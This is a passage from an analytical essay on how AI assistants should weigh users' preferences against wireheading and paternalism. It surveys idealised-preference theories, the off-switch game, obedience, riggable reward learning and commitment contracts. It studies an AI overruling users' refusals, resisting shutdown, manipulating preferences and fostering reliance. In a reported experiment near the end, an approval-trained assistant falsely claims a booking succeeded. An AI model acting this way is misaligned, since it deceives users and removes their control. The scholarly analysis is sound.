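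- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since conspiracy theories usually give people false beliefs and an honest nudge to exercise doesn't. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because once converted, Bob may look back with approval.

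Bounded influence would make lasting improvements difficult. It measures the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline at step *t*. It then sets two limits:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*

Suppose an app helps a smoker lose her desire for cigarettes, and she never wants to smoke again. This moves her preferences 0.3 from the baseline on some scale. After 100 weeks at that distance, the total is 30, even if her preferences changed only in the first few weeks. The total will eventually exceed any fixed budget *B*. The limit δ is meant to control how fast her preferences change, but as written it restricts how far they can ever move from the baseline, even slowly. *Constructive Alignment* presents the five constraints as one possible set and leaves open how to measure the quantities and how strict the limits should be.

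Other recent work shows how hard it is to classify changes in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that some changes in people's moral preferences over time reflect authentic updates to their moral reasoning. It argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and might ignore others, but developers first need to understand why a change happened. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence how people express their preferences, so that their answers better fit the model a learning system assumes. Helping people express what they already want seems less troubling than changing what they want, but a system that can't distinguish the two would record both as a change in θ.

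An AI that can change what people want may also be able to change their meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want. Converted Bob may be grateful to the AI for opening his eyes and approve of how it did so. Developers could rely on the meta-preferences he had before the AI influenced him, but people can have good reasons to revise those too, so this could hold him to his early ideas about who to become. They could instead ask what Bob would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that choosing to be guided by informed, clear thinking is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

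## Acting on what a person would want if better informed

An AI might avoid both wireheading and paternalism by acting on Bob's idealised preferences instead of choosing between his earlier and later selves. These preferences come from Bob, so the AI isn't imposing its own idea of a good life on him. They also exclude his mistakes, so tricking him into feeling satisfied does not satisfy them.

Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

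### From informed desires to extrapolated volition

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave one of the best-known versions of the idea in 1979. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. Suppose a man wants to become a surgeon because he imagines grateful patients. If the desire would fade once he pictured the night shifts and the patients who die, satisfying it probably won't do him much good.

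Giving a person what they would want if better informed works badly when being informed changes what they need. A traveller who knew every street would not want the map that the actual traveller needs. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by making the informed self an advisor. It asks what you, "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning, would want your actual self to want or pursue. The informed traveller would want the actual one to buy a map. A drinker with perfect self-control might like a glass of wine but want his actual self to keep none in the house.

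Yudkowsky's proposal is more ambitious because he designed it for a superintelligent AI serving all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, suggests that people would agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave the toppings alone.

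Extrapolation can correct motives as well as factual beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he really hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. That seems right, but to reach this conclusion the AI has to trust Fred's principles over his hatred. Such a choice is harder to justify when nobody's life is at stake.

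### Would an informed person refuse the electrode?

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider a very capable AI whose goal is to satisfy human desires. The AI might do better by rewiring people to be perfectly satisfied while lying on the ground than by building a world that suits their current desires. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend idealised preferences as a more promising goal. An AI that extrapolates from what Alice wanted before it influenced her gains nothing by rewiring her, because the rewired Alice's wishes don't count.

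Trott's forum post *Alignment* suggests telling a language model to do what a chosen person, as they were before superintelligent AI, would have wanted after careful thought. The model would then have no reason to manipulate that person today. Unlike the initial-reward objective, which held Bob to his first preferences, this goal lets the person's views develop, at least in the AI's prediction of their careful thought.

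The informed person might still choose to be wireheaded, depending on what full, vivid knowledge of an electrode involves. If it means knowing what happened to Olds's rats and to the woman who neglected her family to keep pressing a button, most people would probably refuse. But Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the point of idealising is to give people an accurate understanding of what an option would be like, including how it would feel. To know how the current feels, the informed self may have to experience it, or imagine it so accurately that the effect is much the same. They might then want more of it, as the German patient did when he asked for a higher voltage the day after first feeling it.

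Someone who wants the electrode after this may have discovered how good it is, or the current may simply have caused the desire. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar question about experience machines. Suppose people who try one regularly come to think that being inside it is the highest good. We can't check their new view against the truth about what is good for them to find out whether they have learned something or become addicted, because on this kind of theory the truth is whatever the right idealised self would want.

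Railton's advisor provides a partial answer. A man who has gambled away his house may still long for the casino and also wish that his younger self had never entered one. An advisor who has felt the current could likewise want more of it and still want the actual Alice to stay away. But this works only if the advisor still cares about the things the electrode would crowd out. If the current changed those values too, the advisor would sincerely recommend the electrode.

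Designers could let the advisor learn about the current without feeling it, but they would then have to decide which experiences inform people and which corrupt them. They might instead leave this decision to Alice. Yudkowsky's AI would count a desire only if the person would want it counted, so Alice could exclude any version of herself who had used the electrode. This is sensible for electrodes, but other people would use the same power to exclude any version of themselves who had read a book critical of their religion. As Carlsmith observes, if people's present views about idealisation are final, nothing can show that those views are mistaken.

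These difficulties arise when an experience is powerful enough to change what someone cares about. They matter much less when an assistant is deciding whether to soothe Alice's health worries with false comfort, since she would very likely reject it if she understood her test results.

### Knowing every life at once

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach "unworkable" because nobody could have the knowledge it requires. To say which life would be best for someone, the informed self must know accurately what each possible life would be like. But some experiences, such as a first kiss, one of Sobel's examples, depend on not having had others. The informed self would have to know what every possible first kiss would be like, but after one or two, no further kiss could feel like a first. Wiping its memory each time would solve this, but to compare the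 kisses, it would have to remember them all at once. It isn't obvious that someone who remembers thousands of kisses could still appreciate any of them as a first.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what people can appreciate also depends on their character. A shy person who loves routine won't see the same things in a life at sea as a thrill-seeker would. An advisor who could appreciate every life from the inside might be so unlike the shy person that it is unclear why the shy person should care what the advisor wants.

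Yudkowsky recognises a similar problem. He measures the distance between people and their extrapolated selves by how hard it would be to explain to people what those selves want. At a short distance people would readily agree, at a medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the explanation incomprehensible. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. He would therefore make it much easier for distant selves to veto things than to demand them.

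It is not obvious why even slightly better-informed preferences should have authority. The philosopher David Enoch compares them to a watch. We clean a watch and change its battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading on the watch determined the time, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if Nina's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them. If informed desires give more accurate answers about what is good for her, there must already be facts about that, and an AI could try to find those facts instead.

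By 2009 Sobel was defending the kind of theory he had earlier attacked, though he still thought it faced serious problems. He replies to Enoch that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best might include cleansing their palate and varying the order of the flavours. These steps give them a more accurate taste of each flavour without assuming which one they ought to prefer.

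This reply works well for choices like Alice's dinner. An assistant can correct her mistaken picture of a burger without comparing every life she could lead, so the first-kiss objection needn't stop it. The objection is stronger against an AI that tries to calculate which career or marriage would be best for her.

### Looking for a rational agent inside

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a related idea in behavioural economics. Economists who try to correct for people's biases often treat a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that makes mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. Someone might choose cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Better reasoning wouldn't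 necessarily reveal a fixed preference for either. The person may simply feel like eating cake when they see it first, without being mistaken about anything.

Muehlhauser and Helm come close to the view criticized here. They suggest that each person may have something like a "hidden" utility function in a deliberate, goal-directed part of the brain, which more primitive habits often override. If so, researchers might be able to extract that function and extrapolate from it. But even if the goal-directed part is more consistent, it doesn't necessarily represent the person better than their habits do. Someone's habit of cooking for friends could matter more to them than their careful plan to save time.

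Arbital describes a more modest approach to helping people with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once and see which they pick, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could predict what they would ask for if they learned that their preferences were circular. Or it could let them choose their own toppings and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because they would like the taste would not be helping.

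More reflection won't necessarily resolve such conflicts. The order in which people hear arguments, and even their mood at the time, could affect which ones they trust. The same person might then reach different values by equally reasonable routes, and Carlsmith doubts that any one route must be the correct one. A long comment on *Alignment* collects many versions of this objection. Another commenter accepts that extrapolation can't produce a single best answer, but thinks it could still produce a good one, because people would love many possible worlds compared with their current lives. Carlsmith also allows that a person's possible idealised selves could agree about what to avoid even if they disagree about what is best. That agreement might be enough to guide an AI that only warns people about serious mistakes, but not one that plans their lives.

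### Blending many simple goals

Petersen would give an AI many simple goals and have it work out the larger goal that best fits them together, rather than start from a single, ideally informed self. He calls such an AI "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal".

Petersen's proposal addresses a puzzle about how anything can learn its final goal. To judge one goal better than another, a learner needs a further standard, which then looks like the real final goal. He answers that a goal can start out vague and become more specific. Perhaps Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* always wanted to be happy, and learned that spreading good cheer would make him happier than hoarding money.

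Designers who want an AI to pursue human happiness could reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, people's reports of being happy, certain brain scans and a lack of coercion. None of these is happiness itself, and an AI that pursued only smiles might cover everything in tiny smiling faces. Petersen hopes that an AI that had to balance all these signals would start looking for the one thing that usually underlies them. The method resembles reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust general principles to fit their judgements about particular cases and sometimes revise a judgement to fit the principles.

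Many signals are harder to fake than one, so relying on many gives an AI some protection against wireheading. But a good enough drug could make Alice smile, laugh and report that she was happy, and her brain scans might show the same. If she took it willingly, there would be no coercion to detect. The AI would also need signals about her actual circumstances, such as her health, and would have to give them enough weight to count against the drug.

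The weights given to different objectives can decide the outcome. Petersen discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for research, comfort and culture, giving Harvard 7, 8 and 4, and Columbia 5, 6 and 9.

| Weights for research, comfort and culture | Harvard's total | Columbia's total |
|---|---|---|
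| 1, 1, 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 67 | 61 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because one combination really would be better for them and they don't know which. But they might also agonise because they haven't yet settled what matters most to them, in which case the AI has no answer to discover. Petersen acknowledges that the right mixture of simple goals would be difficult to find, and that developers of a superintelligent AI would probably get only one attempt.

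### Overruling someone in the name of their better self

Suppose Tom asks his assistant to book a winter climb, and he has no other way to book it. The assistant refuses because it predicts that he wouldn't attempt the climb if he were fully informed. It is interfering with him for his own good, and the agreement of an imagined Tom doesn't count as his consent. If the prediction is right, this may be only weak paternalism. If the prediction is wrong, Tom will struggle to prove it, because the assistant can blame any disagreement on his ignorance.

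Railton's requirement that an account of a person's good not be "intolerably alienating" seems to help. It means that what is good for someone must be able to engage them. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition, that the standard for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to their own ends and goals. As Sobel points out, this doesn't limit people's good to what they already want. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may love it, and travellers who ask local people about restaurants don't find the advice alien just because it changes their plans.

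In both of Sobel's examples, though, the person can taste the food and decide that the advice was wrong. If an AI privately calculates what Tom would want and then acts on the result, nobody has tested whether the result engages him. Railton's requirement concerns what makes something good for Tom, so an AI can respect it in theory and still have no right to act on a prediction that Tom hasn't seen.

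Given Yudkowsky's idea of distance, this leaves little room for overruling people. If the informed Tom's reasons are close to Tom's own, the assistant can usually just tell him, and he will agree. If they are too distant to explain, they are alien to him in roughly the sense that Railton wanted to exclude. The remaining cases are mainly those that soft paternalists already allow, in which Tom would accept the explanation but can't take it in.

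Yudkowsky says that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they aren't reliable enough at it and are too inclined to meddle. If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks they should accept Fred's decision. But Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AI needs different precautions. If a genie tried to explain to Fred why his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop talking back and follow orders, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

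He also speculates that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, because people should develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine. This would protect their independence of thought but prevent them from checking what the AI did on their behalf. He considers other safeguards, including a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. If people went on living under such an AI, he would want it to set a few background rules instead of managing individual lives. That would be less intrusive than an assistant that vetted everything Tom tried to book.

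An assistant can avoid most of the paternalism by using idealised preferences only to advise. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred get his diamond, including handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and opening both boxes so he can look. All three get him the diamond, but only opening the boxes lets him correct the mistake himself. Advice is also safer if the assistant has misjudged what someone would want. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives, then spent a week treating the result as decided, without formally committing to it, to see how they slept. An assistant could have done the calculation and still left them that week to reconsider.

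The wording of the advice also matters. If the assistant tells Tom that two parties turned back on his route last week, he can check the report and decide how much it worries him, but he can't check a claim that a wiser Tom would stay at home.

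## Deferring, asking and keeping options open

An assistant that only advises Tom defers to him, even where its own estimate differs. An AI built to satisfy people's preferences may need a reason to defer when it thinks it knows better, and assistance games are an attempt to provide one. In these models a person and an AI share one objective, satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The AI has to infer them, as in other forms of value learning, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names human behaviour as the AI's ultimate source of information.

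### Why an uncertain AI would ask first

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the simplest case, in which an AI is considering an action but is uncertain how much it is worth to a person. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better when the AI is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Such an AI has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person would press it only to stop an action that is also bad by the AI's own objective.

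Suppose Alice's assistant is deciding whether to book her a cookery course. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the course is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant asks and Alice judges perfectly, she accepts a good course and turns down a bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

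Alice may also get it wrong. If she errs at rate *e*, whether the course is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. The more confident the assistant is, the fewer errors it takes:

| Assistant's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
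|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, asking is the better choice only while Alice is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is, so the case for paternalism returns. An assistant that is 99% sure will book the course without asking if it expects Alice to misjudge such things more than one time in a hundred. By the same calculation, it would book the course even if she had already said no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Few people would disagree, but the calculation gives the same result for Alice as for the toddler whenever the numbers are similar.

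The game's payoffs depend only on outcomes. If deciding for herself is also worth something to Alice, as some arguments against paternalism hold, asking her has a higher payoff. One extra unit would raise the threshold in the bottom row from 1% to 11%, but an assistant with a low enough opinion of her judgement would still overrule her.

The example also assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about large matters as small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people seldom get important choices wrong. In their formula, a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 5, Alice would wrongly turn down a course worth 10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. This assumption fits a choice of courses better than it fits smoking, where people accept a large harm because it arrives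 decades later. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI might have, and finds that the AI's choice depends on five statistics.

Developers could make an AI ask more often by keeping it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this extra uncertainty makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many options. They also point out that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information in their game. An assistant that can read Alice's messages might prevent her from answering, learn what she wants from them, and decide for itself.

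### How obedient an assistant should be

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a series of orders to an AI that infers the person's preferences from them. If the AI's model of the person is right, the best policy does at least as well as obeying every order, and better if the person sometimes gives bad ones. As the AI learns, it comes to follow only the orders that serve the person best. It eventually gains most from disobeying the most erratic people, but it takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are poorer evidence.

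This result depends on having the right model. Suppose the assistant explains Alice's food choices by taste, price and health, and she orders from an expensive, greasy diner with bad food because her brother has just opened it. No weighting of taste, price and health explains the order, so the assistant concludes that she has made a mistake and orders from somewhere else. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an AI whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than an AI that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less damage. The AI became more obedient and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

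Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience, and suggest a way for an AI to detect that its model is missing something. The AI obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had known nothing else about the person. The type of AI they favour should nearly always find that it would have, so if it often finds otherwise, it should distrust its model and keep obeying. This is a useful correction to the off-switch calculation, in which the AI can simply attribute a disagreement to Alice's poor judgement.

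*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why even an uncertain AI might not defer. One is that it might not value learning what the person wants. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Both assumptions can fail, because an AI that gives special weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and exact updating is too hard for realistic machines.

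Neth's other reason is that an AI might value learning but not trust what it hears, since people lie about what they want, even to themselves. In Neth's example, an assistant thinks an expensive hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Asking would do no harm if the assistant could ignore the answer, but then it would not be deferring. If 2% of answers were misleading, it would book the hotel whatever the user said.

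An AI that reasons this way may be perfectly rational, and it may be right if its confidence is justified. But much of the appeal of the off-switch game was that developers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, because the AI would defer anyway. Neth points out that developers now have to give the AI the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

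An AI could also have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on evidence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that agents who care about respecting people's preferences are unlikely to be indifferent between resisting a request and letting it take effect, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an assistant could be sure that the cookery course would suit Alice and still not book it after she said no. But developers would have to build in this respect for requests, since uncertainty alone doesn't produce it.

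### When the AI can shape the answer

In the cookery example, Alice's preferences are already fixed when the assistant asks. If the assistant can change them, asking does not protect her from wireheading. Suppose it could spend a week making her dissatisfied with her own cooking, after which the probability that she wants the course would be 0.9. If the assistant goes by the preferences she will have when she answers, and she judges them perfectly, asking is now worth 9 instead of 6, and if she agrees to the course, she will mean it.

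*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child expects to score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. The child also knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process "riggable" because the learner can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

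Removing that kind of bias is not enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is meant to want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal it will receive. It is still equally likely to want White or Black to win, so the process isn't riggable. But it will now always be trying to lose, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer an "uninfluenceable" process, in which the goal depends on facts that the learner can discover but not change. They also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For Alice, the counterfactual might be what she would have wanted if the assistant had never influenced her, but that has the same difficulties as the inaction baseline.

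Even the wording of a question can influence the preferences people state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes an experiment that changed only the wording of the question used to collect people's preferences. A system learning from the new answers more often arrived at near-optimal behaviour. That change helped, but an assistant could also word a question to get a particular answer.

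An assistant may also come to control more of Alice's decisions without changing her wants at all. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that people are always free to ignore. Let ε be the share of someone's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, someone who begins by ignoring the adviser will follow it about half the time after seven messages. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who stops checking an app's directions and a year later can't find the way alone.

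An adviser that is rewarded for approval benefits from making the person rely on it, if it plans far enough ahead. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Checking each message for bad advice wouldn't catch this, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. A continuing limit on influence would cap part of the loss, and clearing the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive, but neither would undo the effects of earlier steering. Alice could refuse advice less and less often even if she kept the right to refuse it throughout.

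### Protecting what Alice is able to do

An assistant could protect Alice's ability to get whatever she might want, instead of working out what she wants. *AvE* (2020) describes agents that learn to increase a person's control over their surroundings without knowing the person's goal. Such an agent clears a path so the person can reach a destination themselves, rather than carrying them there. It can't outperform a helper that knows the goal, but it can be useful when the goal is hard to infer.

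Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more detailed measure. For each goal *g* that a person might have, *C*(*g*) is the probability that they would attain it, reduced if it would take a long time. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)², with the sum running over all possible goals.

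Someone certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and an even chance of achieving any one they choose has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The measure therefore favours options that people can rely on. Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI maximising a long-term version of this measure would follow orders, communicate well and avoid irreversible changes. Their evidence so far comes from proofs and simplified situations.

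Under this approach, the assistant would probably order Alice's burger. A heart attack would put many goals out of her reach, but one burger barely changes that risk, and an assistant that ignored her orders would leave her able to do less. The assistant would also tell her the truth about her test results, because people who are wrong about the facts achieve fewer of their goals.

It also reduces the incentive for wireheading, because the measure counts every goal Alice might have, regardless of which ones she has, so the AI gains nothing by making her wants easier to satisfy. An electrode that absorbed her all day would lower her score by greatly reducing what she could do. But if the AI changed her wants and left her abilities intact, her score would stay the same.

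Paternalism remains possible because an AI can value Alice's options more than she does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that maximising a person's power may conflict with their goal when pursuing it rules out other goals. If Alice wants to sell her flat and put everything into a bakery, an AI that maximised her options might try to stop her. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can also reduce bystanders' power. Heitzig and Potham respond to conflicts between people by giving more weight to those with less power.

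The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a deeper objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Empowering people means helping them do what they want, but an AI can change what they want, and Byrnes finds no principled way to separate good counsel from manipulation. Penalising an AI for every change in someone's wants would also penalise it for telling them true facts. An AI with no interest in what people end up believing would explain things badly. Checking that people are still effective agents would not rule out manipulation either, because someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could pursue them cleverly. Byrnes suspects that our idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's real choices have no outside causes. That picture would make less sense to an AI the better it could predict people.

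In the comments, John Wentworth argues that a workable distinction probably exists. He reasons that a general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and the processes working on each part must not overwrite one another's goals, so any capable AI would need some internal rule against manipulation. Byrnes replies that human thought isn't divided so neatly, because people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one. Wentworth answers that people often lose sight of the larger goal. He concedes that even if he is right, his argument doesn't tell developers what the rule is.

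*Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate, or when their values or actions are not authentically their own. This definition would cover the brainwashing case, and it implies that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them even if it means well. Developers would still need a test of authenticity, and Byrnes doubts that they can find something similar. But his objection is a bigger problem for an AI that searches for the best way to influence people than for an assistant with a few definite prohibitions. For example, lying to Alice about her test results is wrong wherever developers draw the general line between authentic and inauthentic values.

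### Commitments made in advance

In January, Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. In medicine, such a request is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes Ryan Spellecy's definition, in which people commit themselves to a treatment because they suspect they won't be willing or able to follow it later.

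Many people who might need such contracts want them. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 people with the condition gave for their views on the idea. 82% were in favour, and most of them said illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 who were against, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid. The survey went to a charity's mailing list and only about 6% of the people on it completed the survey, so the results may not reflect patients' views in general.

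According to Gergel and colleagues, the main concern is how to be sure that a patient's judgement is impaired when doctors enforce the contract. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. Alice is certainly competent in March, when she is only hungry, so only her earlier agreement could justify the assistant in refusing her.

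Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present, explains why she might agree. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2017) gives the example of someone who counts future effort at a third of its real size. Suppose Alice discounts everything in the future this way, and a burger gives her 4 units of pleasure now and costs 9 units of health later. At dinner time the 9 feels like 3, so she orders. In January the pleasure and the cost were both in the future and shrank equally, so the burger looked like a bad idea. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies people who foresee this and restrict their own later choices, for instance by setting deadlines.

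The restriction can discourage a choice without banning it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" commitments, which remove an option, from "soft" ones, which make it less attractive. Suppose Alice faces an immediate penalty of 2 for ordering a burger. At dinner time, an ordinary burger is then worth 2 to her and the harm to her health feels like 3, so she doesn't order. If a burger at an old friend's birthday is worth 15, she accepts the penalty and orders it. A ban would have prevented both orders, even though the birthday burger was worth the full harm of 9.

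Alice's January request said nothing about how she could cancel it, and a good assistant would have asked. A reasonable rule might be:

- Alice chooses what the contract covers and how long a cancellation takes, such as one day.
- She can cancel at any time without giving a reason.
- The contract ends after three months unless she renews it.
- The assistant answers her questions but doesn't try to persuade her to make, renew or cancel the contract.

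Under this rule, the assistant would decline to order the burger tonight, remind her why, and offer to cancel the contract from tomorrow. If she has changed her mind because her doctor said an occasional burger was fine, she waits one day and doesn't have to convince anyone. She can also walk to the burger bar, so the assistant's refusal is a soft commitment in practice.

A contract like this reduces both dangers. Alice agreed to the refusal in advance, which makes it much less paternalistic, and the assistant has to act on wishes she formed before it could soothe her. The expiry date limits what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", in which an AI keeps someone tied to their earlier preferences. But an assistant that benefits from her later satisfaction could still coax her into cancelling, so much of the protection comes from the ban on persuasion. Contracts also can't help with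 choices that nobody foresaw.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that matching a person's preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. For a general-purpose assistant they prefer norms suited to its role, and suggest four features of a good one:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another.
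- It recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision, and takes no side on which option is best.
- It respects the values behind a person's requests and lets them develop without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

When Alice asks for fast food, an assistant following these norms might mention her January request once, ask whether she wants to set it aside, and order if she says yes. It wouldn't tell her that burgers are harmless. The norms rule out the worst forms of both failures, since they forbid the assistant to manipulate her or try to run her life. They also give it a reason to defer that doesn't depend on how often she is wrong. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. An assistant convinced that Alice values her health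 most could use this to justify refusing her order.

Norms can also conflict with what a user wants from an assistant. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well assistants support human agency, which it defines as people's capacity to shape their future by acting deliberately. It reports signs that supporting agency conflicts with training models to follow instructions, and acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants that score lower. If Alice just wants dinner, an assistant that insists on helping her reflect imposes its own idea of how she should decide.

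Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the norms, and suggest training assistants on human judgements of good assistance, including written principles. This avoids having to define manipulation exactly, because people can often recognise it without a definition. Byrnes discusses a similar approach and worries that a capable AI could gradually shift those judgements. Slow changes are also hard to judge from single conversations. Someone rating an honest, polite exchange about a burger cannot tell that it is the two-hundredth, or that Alice no longer decides what to eat without asking the assistant.

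## How current assistants handle the choice

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the closest thing to wireheading that researchers have measured in today's assistants. Researchers have measured paternalism much less.

### Training an assistant on its users' approval

In the thumbs-up experiment mentioned earlier, which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran in 2024, another language model played the users. A booking assistant learned to claim that it had made a reservation when the booking system had failed, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behaviour, the models learned to identify them and treated everyone else normally. A developer who checked only the average conversation would probably have missed the behaviour.

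The invented reservation is a clear case of wireheading by false belief, since a customer's approval normally indicates that a table is waiting. But the experiment involved no real customers, so it doesn't show how often real people would be fooled.

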